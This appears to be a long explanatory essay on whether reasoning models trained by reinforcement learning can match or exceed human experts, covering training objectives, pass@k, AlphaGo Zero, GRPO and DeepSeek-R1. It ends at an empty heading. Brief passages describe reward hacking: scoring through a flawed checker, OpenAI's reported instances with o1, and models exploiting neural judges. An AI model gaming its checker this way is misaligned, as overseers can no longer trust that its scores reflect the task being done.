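# Can reasoning models trained to find better answers, not just likelier ones, match or exceed human experts?

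## Likelier answers, better answers and what counts as expert level

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of existing text, most of it written by people.

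A reasoning model starts as a base model, which its developers train further, mainly by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a checker gives each one a numerical score called the reward, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The checker can be a program, an experiment, another model or a person. Before giving its final answer, a reasoning model writes out its working, called the chain of thought, which may include trial calculations, checks and abandoned attempts. The working is made of ordinary tokens, and every later token depends on it, so more working can change the answer.

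The first widely known reasoning model was o1, which OpenAI previewed on 12 September 2024 and released in full that December. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), says reinforcement learning was supposed to teach the large language model (LLM) to recognise and correct its mistakes, break tricky steps into simpler ones, and try a different approach when the current one was failing. Accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes o1 as combining prediction, which the base model supplies, with decision, which comes from an implicit search in the chain of thought.

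### Two objectives

Training on human text maximises an average log-probability. For a text of N tokens the quantity is

(1/N) × Σ log P(token i | all tokens before it).

The logarithm heavily penalizes a model for giving a tiny probability to something a person actually wrote. The formula does not take into account whether the text is true.

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, which is the average of the reward r(question, answer) over questions and the model's own answers to them. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is the probability of answering correctly, which *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the pass rate. The formula no longer includes human text, although the model retains everything it learned from that text. When a program can mark the answers, the method is called reinforcement learning with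 verifiable rewards (RLVR).

On some questions, most people give a wrong answer. For example, half might write A and 30% B, both wrong, while 20% write C, which is right.

| Answer | Share of people who give it | Model that perfectly maximises log-probability | Model that perfectly maximises reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| B (wrong) | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| C (right) | 20% | 20% | 100% |

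If the model gives the three answers probabilities a, b and c, its score as a predictor is 0.5 log a + 0.3 log b + 0.2 log c. Among probabilities that add up to one, the score is highest at a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and c = 0.2. A perfect predictor therefore gives each answer as often as people do, including the wrong ones, and a sampled answer is right one time in five. Always taking the model's most likely answer is always wrong, since that answer is A and the correct one is C. Sampling 64 answers and taking a vote would hardly ever return C either.

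A model that puts 98% on C and 1% on each of the others has an expected reward of 0.98, against 0.2 for the imitator. But it is much worse at predicting what people write. The average natural log probability it gives to human answers is about −3.69, against −1.03 for the imitator, where higher is better. On this question, a model that gets closer to always being right becomes worse at predicting human text.

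The logarithm is not to blame for this. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* considers maximising the log-probability of the *correct* answer, and that objective would also put everything on C. With p for the pass rate,

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …],

and ordinary reinforcement learning works on the first term alone. The choice between the two affects emphasis. Compared with the plain pass rate, the logarithm multiplies the push on each question by 1/p, so a question with a 20% pass rate gets five times the weight and one with a 1% pass rate a hundred times. What matters for the imitator in the table is the target, which is whatever people wrote.

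The last column of the table is idealised because it assumes that the model sometimes produces C to begin with and that the checker marks C as right. If the checker wrongly accepted A, the same training would lead to 100% on A. Scoring well through a flaw in the checker, without doing the task, is called reward hacking, and OpenAI reported instances of it when it tested o1. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts reinforcement learning with training one model on another's answers by log-probability. The log-probability objective spreads the model's probability over everything its teacher might produce, including mistakes. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on correct answers, but this can make solutions that were already rare even rarer.

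### One attempt and many

Models usually draw their tokens partly at random, so the same question can bring a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Let p be the chance that a single attempt is right. That chance is called pass@1. The chance that at least one of k attempts is right is pass@k, and for independent attempts

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

because all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The imitator in the table, with p = 0.2, reaches 67% at five attempts, 89% at ten and 99% at twenty.

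For a whole test, the formula has to be applied to each problem separately. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 hand-written problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. A hundred attempts would have solved practically all of them if every problem had the same 28.8% chance per attempt, but the chances varied enormously. Three problems printed in the paper had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At 0.005, a hundred attempts produce a correct solution only 39% of the time.

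Nobody knows p exactly, so Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the c correct ones and computed 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. This is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one correct attempt. Putting the measured success rate into the simpler formula gives a result that is too low on average. Researchers still use the 2021 estimator, for instance in *CodeForge-MA* (2026). At k = 1 it equals the share of correct answers.

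A high pass@k is only useful to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. With a hundred attempts per problem, a further-trained version of Codex produced at least one working program for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers instead picked the program with the highest average log-probability under the model, without running the tests, the figure fell to 44.5%. Producing, comparing and revising several candidates while answering is called search, and it can change a model's score substantially. On the AIME, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% by taking the most common of 64 answers, and 93% by ranking 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function.

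Reliability, the chance that all k attempts are right, is p^k, so it falls as k grows while pass@k rises. A model that is right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of getting through ten such tasks without an error, even though its pass@10 on any one of them is almost 100%.

### Which experts, and on what terms

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask "compared to which humans?" The answers in the literature differ greatly.

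Some standards for AI are set below expert level, so a model can meet them and still be useless to a specialist. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures artificial general intelligence against "a well-educated adult". Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose comparing models with a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school.

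*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) introduced a finer scale, the "Levels of AGI". As reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), the scale defines "competent" as at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" as at least the 90th and "virtuoso" as at least the 99th, with a superhuman level above them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further. The objection seems fair, because the 90th percentile of everyone who can write a program is a very different standard from the 90th percentile of professional programmers.

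Studies that hire people usually compare models with working professionals. The evaluation organisation METR recruited specialists in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They had about five years of relevant experience on average. Only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, so matching such a professional does not mean near-perfect work. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in choosing experiments, uses a stricter baseline, the best attempt from at least two researchers on each task. This is pass@k applied to people, with a small k, and it is still some way below the best person in the field. Burnell and colleagues point out that the top score in any human sample is an unreliable reference because its uncertainty is hard to quantify.

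Teams and whole fields are harder to beat than any individual. Genewein and colleagues reserve the word superintelligence for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years using 2010 technology. They fix the date because better tools make people more capable and would otherwise keep raising the standard. Exceeding everything a field has produced is a different claim, and in one respect an easier one, because an otherwise mediocre mathematician can do it on one point by proving a single new theorem.

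Whether a model outperforms human experts can depend on the test conditions. OpenAI gave a version of o1 with extra programming training the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, under the contestants' limits of ten hours in total and 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, placing it at the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The time allowed can also change the result. In *PaperBench* (2025), where models and people tried to reproduce published AI research, o1 led at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and people overtook it after 24 hours. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, requires developers to state how much time and what resources human participants had, because too little time or a weak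 incentive produces an artificially low human score.

Whether a model matches an expert at equal cost depends on when they are compared. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to thirteen a year since 2023. At that rate, a model that matches an expert today at a hundred times the expert's fee could do so for the same fee within a few years, without any gain in ability.

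Human guidance is easy to overlook when judging what a model can do. If a mathematician chooses the problem, rejects four bad approaches and suggests the key lemma, the result belongs to the mathematician and the model together. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from performance, and *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) lists their roles for an AI system as tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. The harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts, also makes it hard to credit a result to the model alone. Burnell and colleagues would test model and harness as one system. They accept the odd consequence that a model counts as more intelligent with better software around it, much as a person would with a calculator.

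### What each kind of evidence can support

Contests come closest to a fair comparison between models and people. Everyone gets the same problems and time limit, and the entrants often include some of the best people in their age group or profession. A high placing is therefore evidence that a model can match strong individuals given equal time. The result covers only the people who entered and problems that somebody can solve in a few hours, and a single sitting is weak evidence of reliability.

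A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, is better suited to measuring reliability, because researchers can run hundreds of questions many times over. The human scores usually come from a hired sample, so the comparison holds only for the people in that sample. OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and reported that o1 had surpassed them, but cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects". The questions also have to be kept private, since a model trained on them may be recalling the answers. Because the answers are already known, a benchmark of this kind cannot show whether a model can go beyond existing knowledge in its field.

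If a system solves an open problem and its answer survives checking, it has exceeded everything the field had produced on that problem. Checking is most secure in mathematics, where authors can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. But a single solved problem may be the best of many attempts, so its significance depends on how many problems the developers tried, at what cost, how much people helped, and whether any expert had seriously worked on it. Solving ten problems out of ten would be a much greater achievement than solving ten out of ten thousand.

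Paid jobs give the most direct comparison with a typical professional. They have a real brief, a deadline, a price and someone who has to accept the work. Burnell and colleagues think benchmarks of ability cannot replace end-to-end tests like these. For such work, METR's time horizon gives the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a four-hour horizon at 50% fails half of the four-hour tasks, which few clients would tolerate from a contractor. Where no test can settle whether the work is good, the verdict also depends on the judge's taste. And since most paid work is routine for the people who do it, success at it is little evidence of how a model compares with the best individual in the field.

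## What a model trained only to predict human text can reach

A base model learns by matching what people have written, which suggests that it can never do better than those people. More text and computing power would help it imitate them more closely, including their mistakes. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) similarly argues that even reliable expert data "may impose a ceiling" on the performance of programs that copy experts' decisions.

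*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) adds that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs cannot be in the training text, because nobody has written them yet. A model would also learn people's mistaken ways of thinking. Silver and Sutton suggest that a model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by the spirits in things, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago might have used Newtonian mechanics. People got from each theory to the next by making hypotheses and testing them against the world. Silver and Sutton conclude that imitation alone "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks".

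The argument works well for a model that perfectly copies one person. But training text comes from many people, who make different mistakes and know different things, and some of it records events that none of them could have predicted. A model that predicts this text well can therefore outperform the people who wrote it in several ways.

### Averaging out mistakes

If three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. That is the chance that all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). With eleven such judges, the majority is right 75.3% of the time.

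If judges who are each right 60% of the time all make the same mistakes, their majority is also right 60% of the time, however many vote. Real groups fall somewhere between this case and one where the judges' mistakes are independent. Suppose 30% of the questions fool everybody, and each judge independently gets six out of seven of the others right. Each judge still scores 60%, but a majority can't score above 70%, whatever the size of the group. On questions where each judge is right less than half the time, voting makes the result worse. For example, if eleven independent judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 24.7% of the time.

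A language model can take something like a vote without anyone organising one. Developers control how it picks tokens with a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 the model samples tokens with the probabilities it has learned, and near 0 it picks the most probable token almost every time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that at temperature 1 a perfect predictor cannot beat its best teacher. If k experts contribute equally to every question, the predictor's probabilities are the average of theirs, and so is its expected reward:

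R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k)/k.

A model that reproduces the mix of answers in its training text can't do better on average than the best person who contributed to it. At low temperature, the model instead gives the answer with the most combined support, which amounts to a majority vote and can beat every individual. This can work even with text from one person, if that person knows the right answers and only makes random mistakes.

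Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess by training small neural networks, of the type used for language models, on games from the website Lichess. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. All three learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. Each network then played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish at each of three difficulty levels. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

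At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 networks both played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone whose games they had seen. They surpassed those players only at low temperatures. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. For the 1000 network, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This would be expected if weak players lose mostly through occasional blunders that other weak players would have avoided.

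The 1500 network did not exceed a rating of 1500. Zhang and colleagues think this is because better players' choices vary less. In common positions, the spread of moves did shrink as the rating limit rose. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who blunders at random, but players rated 1500 share weaknesses that 2000 players do not have, and a vote does not correct these. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the researchers could measure the spread only in positions that recur often, mostly openings and endgames.

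A rating of 1500 is also modest. The weakest Stockfish level in the test was rated about 1550, and the 1000 network would probably lose more games to it than it won. The experiment therefore shows a model beating weak players by removing their slips, but provides little evidence about whether one could beat masters by copying masters. Zhang and colleagues say the experiment offers no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert could not devise.

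Averaging can achieve much more when the wrong answers are scattered, because the right answer then only has to be the most common one. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large set of facts and simulated experts who each had some of them wrong. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs generated from the experts' beliefs. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it always took its most probable answer. When it instead sampled answers according to their probability (temperature 1), its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. The simulated experts made their errors independently, which favors averaging, because real people often pick up the same misconception from the same source.

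### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Someone can write "8,633 = 89 × 97" by choosing two prime numbers and multiplying them. A model that has read only "8,633 =" has to factorise the number to predict the rest, and nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer when the primes are large. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (GPTs are OpenAI's series of language models), the AI-safety writer Yudkowsky (2023) uses lists of such products to argue that predicting a text can take more intelligence than producing it.

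His other examples are closer to ordinary writing. The results section of a scientific paper reports an experiment's outcome, which the researchers may have been unable to predict. A news story reports events that perhaps no human could have foreseen. People also spend hours or days writing text that the model has to predict token by token, with limited computation for each token. Even human errors are hard to predict, because knowing exactly which mistake a person is about to make requires understanding that person, and someone with that understanding need not be prone to the same mistake.

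Yudkowsky concludes that the task GPTs are trained on is "harder than being an actual human". Commenters on his post objected that this compares perfect performance at one task with ordinary human performance at another. Nearly every task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, can be done better than humans do it, so the comparison is little help in predicting how far a particular model will get. Yudkowsky says that GPT will obviously not succeed at factorising large numbers. The objection doesn't refute the narrower claim that training on prediction keeps rewarding improvement after a model has reached human ability. Human authorship of the text therefore doesn't set a mathematical limit on what the model can learn from it.

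There is also direct evidence that predicting text and writing it are different skills. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), people guessed the next token of ordinary web text and did consistently worse than GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which were small models even then. A model can therefore be better than people at the prediction it was trained to do and still write much worse than they do. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that such a model may still plan poorly, and that its advantage in prediction may come partly from storing more general knowledge than a person can.

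### Combining what different people know

People tend to write about subjects they know. Cunningham (2023) writes in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that a model that predicts the typical answer will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist. It will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. This helps only on topics where knowledgeable people write more than everyone else, and on some topics, such as conspiracy theories, the people who write the most may be the least accurate.

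Unlike a simple vote, this works even when most people share a misconception. Abreu and colleagues tested it with simulated experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts and concentrated on different areas. The model reached nearly perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and each wrote mostly about facts they had right. Its accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about things they did not know.

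A model trained only to predict human text outperforms any single person across a broad set of questions, because no one is an expert in hydrology, entomology and law. Cunningham calls this "strong" superhuman performance, and uses "super-strong" for a model that beats the best human on each question. The model can't reach super-strong performance by drawing on the right specialist for each question, because that specialist already knows everything the model takes from them.

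To go further, a model has to combine facts. If one person knows which village a painter was born in and another knows which river runs through that village, neither can say which river the painter was born beside. A model trained on the writing of both might. Abreu and colleagues built such questions from their fictional facts, making sure that no simulated expert knew both facts needed for an answer. They trained Llama 3.2, with about a billion parameters, on the individual facts and on up to 80,000 worked combinations that single experts did know. It learned nearly all the individual facts. It got 34% of the new combinations right, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules based on which names tend to occur together.

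Accuracy rose to over 60% when the model wrote out the connecting fact before answering. No source could answer the whole question, but writing down the village splits it into two questions that individual sources could answer. This is a gain over every source, but a limited one. Each question needed only two facts, the model had seen many examples of the same kind of combination, and it still got more than a third of them wrong. The experiment also did not test what Abreu and colleagues call skill discovery, where a model finds an ability that none of its sources had.

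In 2023 Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model correctly answered a question that no human could. He pointed out that many tests would have missed such a case because they score models against human answers. A model would lose marks for correcting a mistake that all the graders shared.

### A correct answer that nobody has written

Giving probability to a correct answer that never appears in the training text doesn't improve a model's score for predicting that text. Suppose 60% of writers answer a question with A and 40% with B, and both are wrong. If a model moves a tenth of its probability for each to the right answer, C, its probabilities for A and B are multiplied by 0.9. This lowers its average log-probability on the human answers by about 0.105, so further training on the same text pushes the model back towards A and B.

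Training does not directly penalise D on a question that never came up in the text. Whether the model gives D any probability depends on how it generalises from what else it has learned, as in the experiment with combined facts. It may generalise surprisingly well, but if D appears among its answers, nothing in the training marks it as better than the wrong ones.

A model might even have the information needed for a better answer but not give that answer. Cunningham imagines a model trained on a large set of astronomical observations that contain a pattern no scientist has noticed. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, the model should answer as an astronomer would, using the accepted theory. But if given the opening words of an observation, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should predict what the instruments would show, and that prediction could follow the unnoticed pattern.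 The example shows that text can contain both people's opinions and records of what happened, and that only the records can contradict the opinions.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Computer Go offers a close comparison between learning from people and learning from results. AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, started with thousands of amateur and professional games (DeepMind, 2017). A neural network first learned to predict the experts' moves and then improved by reinforcement learning. The program combined this network with a second one, which estimated who was winning, and with a search through possible continuations. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

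AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Its network started with random settings, so its first moves were random. For each position, the network proposed moves and estimated the chance of winning, and a search used these estimates to look ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations in about 0.4 seconds. The search usually found a better move than the network had proposed. The program played both sides this way until one won. Training then adjusted the network to match the moves the search had selected and to predict the winner. A better network made the next search stronger, which produced better games to learn from.

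After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It had rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and it eventually favored variations they had not known.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted 60.4% of them correctly in test games, then a record, and it stayed better than the self-taught network at predicting human moves. The self-taught player still defeated it within the first 24 hours of training, which is consistent with the earlier table.

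A program that starts from human data can still surpass people. AlphaGo Master had the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online. It then lost 89–11 to a larger version of AlphaGo Zero, but Master also relied on features of the game that its developers had designed by hand, so the loss cannot be confidently attributed to starting from human games.

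AlphaGo Zero had advantages in Go that most problems don't offer. The program had the exact rules, so it could work out the result of any sequence of moves without trying it in the world. A simple scoring procedure could identify the winner of every finished game without human judgement. Practice was limited only by computing power, and the opponent was always exactly as strong as the learner. A doctor choosing a treatment cannot simulate the patient this exactly, may wait years for the outcome, and cannot replay the case with a different drug. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that programs of this kind did not move from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended ones.

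AlphaGo Zero also had the advantage that even random play produces a winner, so it could learn from its first game. Random strings of tokens practically never form a correct proof or a working program, so a language model that started from scratch and learned only from outcomes would have almost no successes to build on. A model first trained to predict human text already gets some answers right.

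## Training a model on whether its answers are right

A base model that solves a hard problem one time in six already gives reinforcement learning some right answers to favor over the wrong ones. RLVR uses those right answers in a short cycle that developers repeat thousands of times.

### One round of training

The training program draws a problem with a known answer, such as a contest question whose answer is 204. The model writes a group of solutions, often 16. A checker compares each final answer with the known one and scores it 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities. Each token in a solution that scored above the group's average becomes slightly more probable in that context, and each token in a below-average solution becomes slightly less probable. The process then repeats with the updated model and new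 problems.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives "better than average" an exact meaning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, define the advantage of a solution as

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose 2 of 8 solutions are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right solution gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The fewer right solutions there are, the more strongly training raises the probability of each one.

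| Right solutions out of 8 | Advantage of each right one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to push | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to push |

Every token in a solution gets the same advantage. If a correct solution contains a pointless step, training reinforces that step too. This averages out only over many attempts, because useful steps turn up more often in right solutions than in wrong ones. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization* cites earlier research suggesting that a few tokens often decide whether a solution succeeds. If so, most of each update goes to tokens that made little difference.

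GRPO also limits how much one batch of solutions can change the model. It compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote the solution. With the settings in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a token in a good solution no longer affects the update once it is 28% more probable than before, and a token in a bad solution no longer affects it once it is 20% less probable. DeepSeek added a penalty for differing from an earlier copy of the model, and replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps.

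An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate from a half-written solution how well it will turn out. That is difficult when the model may later reverse what it has written so far. GRPO uses the group's average instead. When Guo and colleagues compared the two on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse at its usual settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. The main benefit of GRPO is therefore that it needs less computation and is simpler to run.

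### Problems that teach nothing

When the 8 solutions are all wrong or all right, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

For a model with pass rate p, a group of G independent solutions contains both right and wrong answers with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With 16 solutions per group, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong solutions is 81% at a pass rate of 10%, 15% at 1% and 1.6% at 0.1%. At 0.1%, the model has to write about a thousand solutions for each mixed group it can learn from. The one correct solution in such a group then gets a large advantage, +3.87. The model can therefore learn from hard problems as long as it occasionally solves them, though this takes many attempts. Practice on easier problems may also raise the pass rate on harder ones until they start to produce mixed groups.

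Developers can at least avoid wasting effort on groups with identical marks. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) reached a higher final pass rate by leaving these groups out of the calculation. They raised it further by permanently dropping any problem the model had solved in at least 90% of its attempts.

*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* uses a second model, already trained from the same base model with ordinary RLVR, to assist the model being trained. In each group of 16 solutions, one includes occasional tokens from the second model, at points where the model being trained assigns a high probability to a token that the second model rates as unlikely. Training uses the assisted solution only if its answer is right, and the assistance stops after 60 steps. This reduced the number of training steps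 needed. But because both models come from the same base model, the technique offers little for problems that neither can solve.

### From expert iteration to DeepSeek-R1

Training models on their own successes predates reasoning models. In expert iteration, which researchers introduced in 2017 with the board game Hex, a network repeatedly learns to imitate the moves a search finds, much as AlphaGo Zero's network did.

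STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, brought a similar loop to language models in 2022. A model wrote out its reasoning for questions with known answers. The researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, trained the model to predict that text, and repeated the process. When the model failed, they showed it the right answer and asked for reasoning that led there, so that it could also learn from questions it could not yet solve. STaR discarded the failed attempts, whereas GRPO also trains on them, making their tokens less likely.

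DeepSeek took the reward-only approach much further in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Developers usually train a base model to imitate worked solutions before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage because it suspected that human solutions would restrict what the model tried. Guo and colleagues note that written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that produced them.

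DeepSeek used a short template that instructed the model to reason first and then answer. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for following this format. Simple programs computed both. To check correctness, they compared mathematical answers with a reference and ran code on tests. DeepSeek did not use another neural network to judge the reasoning, because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges. It also left out mathematical proofs, because their correctness was hard to determine automatically.

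At each step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 problems. Over 10,400 steps, it wrote about 5.3 million solutions, slightly more than the games AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days. The run used 512 chips for about 198 hours. DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000, not counting the base model.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Both results are well above the average human entrant's score, though entrants are high-school students. On the hardest level of MATH, another set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

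Some of this could be because the model had seen the questions, or versions of them, in training. Students sat the 2024 AIME months before the base model's training data ended in July 2024. DeepSeek filtered out matching passages, but the filter may have missed paraphrases. China's 2024 national high-school olympiad took place after the data ended, so it is a cleaner test. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's general assistant built on the same base model.

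### Rechecking and changing course

DeepSeek did not reward R1-Zero for length, checking or second attempts, but the model's solutions grew steadily longer during training. DeepSeek counted uses of ten words associated with reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many by the end. Longer solutions contain more words of every kind, which may explain part of the increase. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

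In one example, an intermediate version of the model had to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared the equation twice and reached an expression containing x⁴. Then it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back to the original equation to recheck the steps.

The reward can produce behavior such as rechecking without anyone defining it. If solutions that include a recheck are right more often than those that don't, the tokens that begin a recheck will have a positive advantage on average, and the model will write them more often. DeepSeek's choices still had some influence. Accuracy and solution length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length.

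The base model must already have been able to produce some form of these behaviors, because GRPO can only reinforce what the model has written. Guo and colleagues say that the mathematics and code in the training text had shown the base model a lot of worked reasoning. Some web pages in that text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. On their account, the base model could already produce plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning picked out the good ones. They do not report how often the untrained model rechecked its work or changed its approach, so their word counts are better evidence of growth during training than of which habits the model started with.

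DeepSeek later collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, used people and a language model to make them more readable, and trained the base model to imitate them. This version scored 59.0% on the AIME before it had any reinforcement learning of its own, compared with the base model's 15.6%. The examples probably taught it to use what it already knew in longer, more careful working, since a few thousand seem too few to teach that much new mathematics. Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning also adds new ability.

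R1-Zero was not rewarded for readability, and its working sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, therefore combined reward with imitation. DeepSeek took the model trained on the rewritten examples and applied reinforcement learning, adding a reward for keeping to one language that slightly reduced performance. It then sampled many new solutions and kept about 600,000 correct ones, much as STaR had done. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, retrained on the whole set, and finished with more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, barely above R1-Zero, but its programming contest rating was 2029, compared with 1444 for R1-Zero.

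R1's written reasoning often reads like a person thinking aloud, but people had edited its early training examples into that style. Guo and colleagues warn that the vivid reasoning patterns mainly reflect DeepSeek's engineering. R1-Zero is better evidence of what the reward alone produced.

### How performance rises with more training

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour) on finding out what further reinforcement learning buys. They trained mostly a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its pass rate on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of the training. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

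R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting pass rate and R_max is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the value for the researchers' own recipe in one comparison, the model makes 20% of the gain by half of C_mid, 50% by C_mid, 80% by twice C_mid and 94% by four times C_mid, so further doublings add little.

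The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. Such forecasts let developers compare methods without running each one to the end, which matters because some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones.

The ceiling depends on the method and the model. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer solutions slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A much larger model surpassed the small model's final result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation. Other choices, such as how to normalise the advantages, mostly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. The fitted ceiling of 0.61 is therefore a limit for one recipe and one model on one set of problems, and is weak evidence about reasoning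 models in general.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the flattening at the top usually appears only late in training, beyond the budget of most runs. Below that point a simpler rule works, in which each doubling of computation adds the same number of percentage points:

R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C/C_ref),

where C_ref is a reference amount of computation and b is the slope. This cannot continue forever, since a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. Both formulas fitted the measured part of the runs almost perfectly. Their forecasts were highly reliable up to twice the fitted computation in mathematics, but they varied more in programming and planning, where training was noisier. Doubling is also a small step compared with the increases that laboratories have made between models, and a close fit over one doubling is weak evidence about a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

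### One mark for a long attempt

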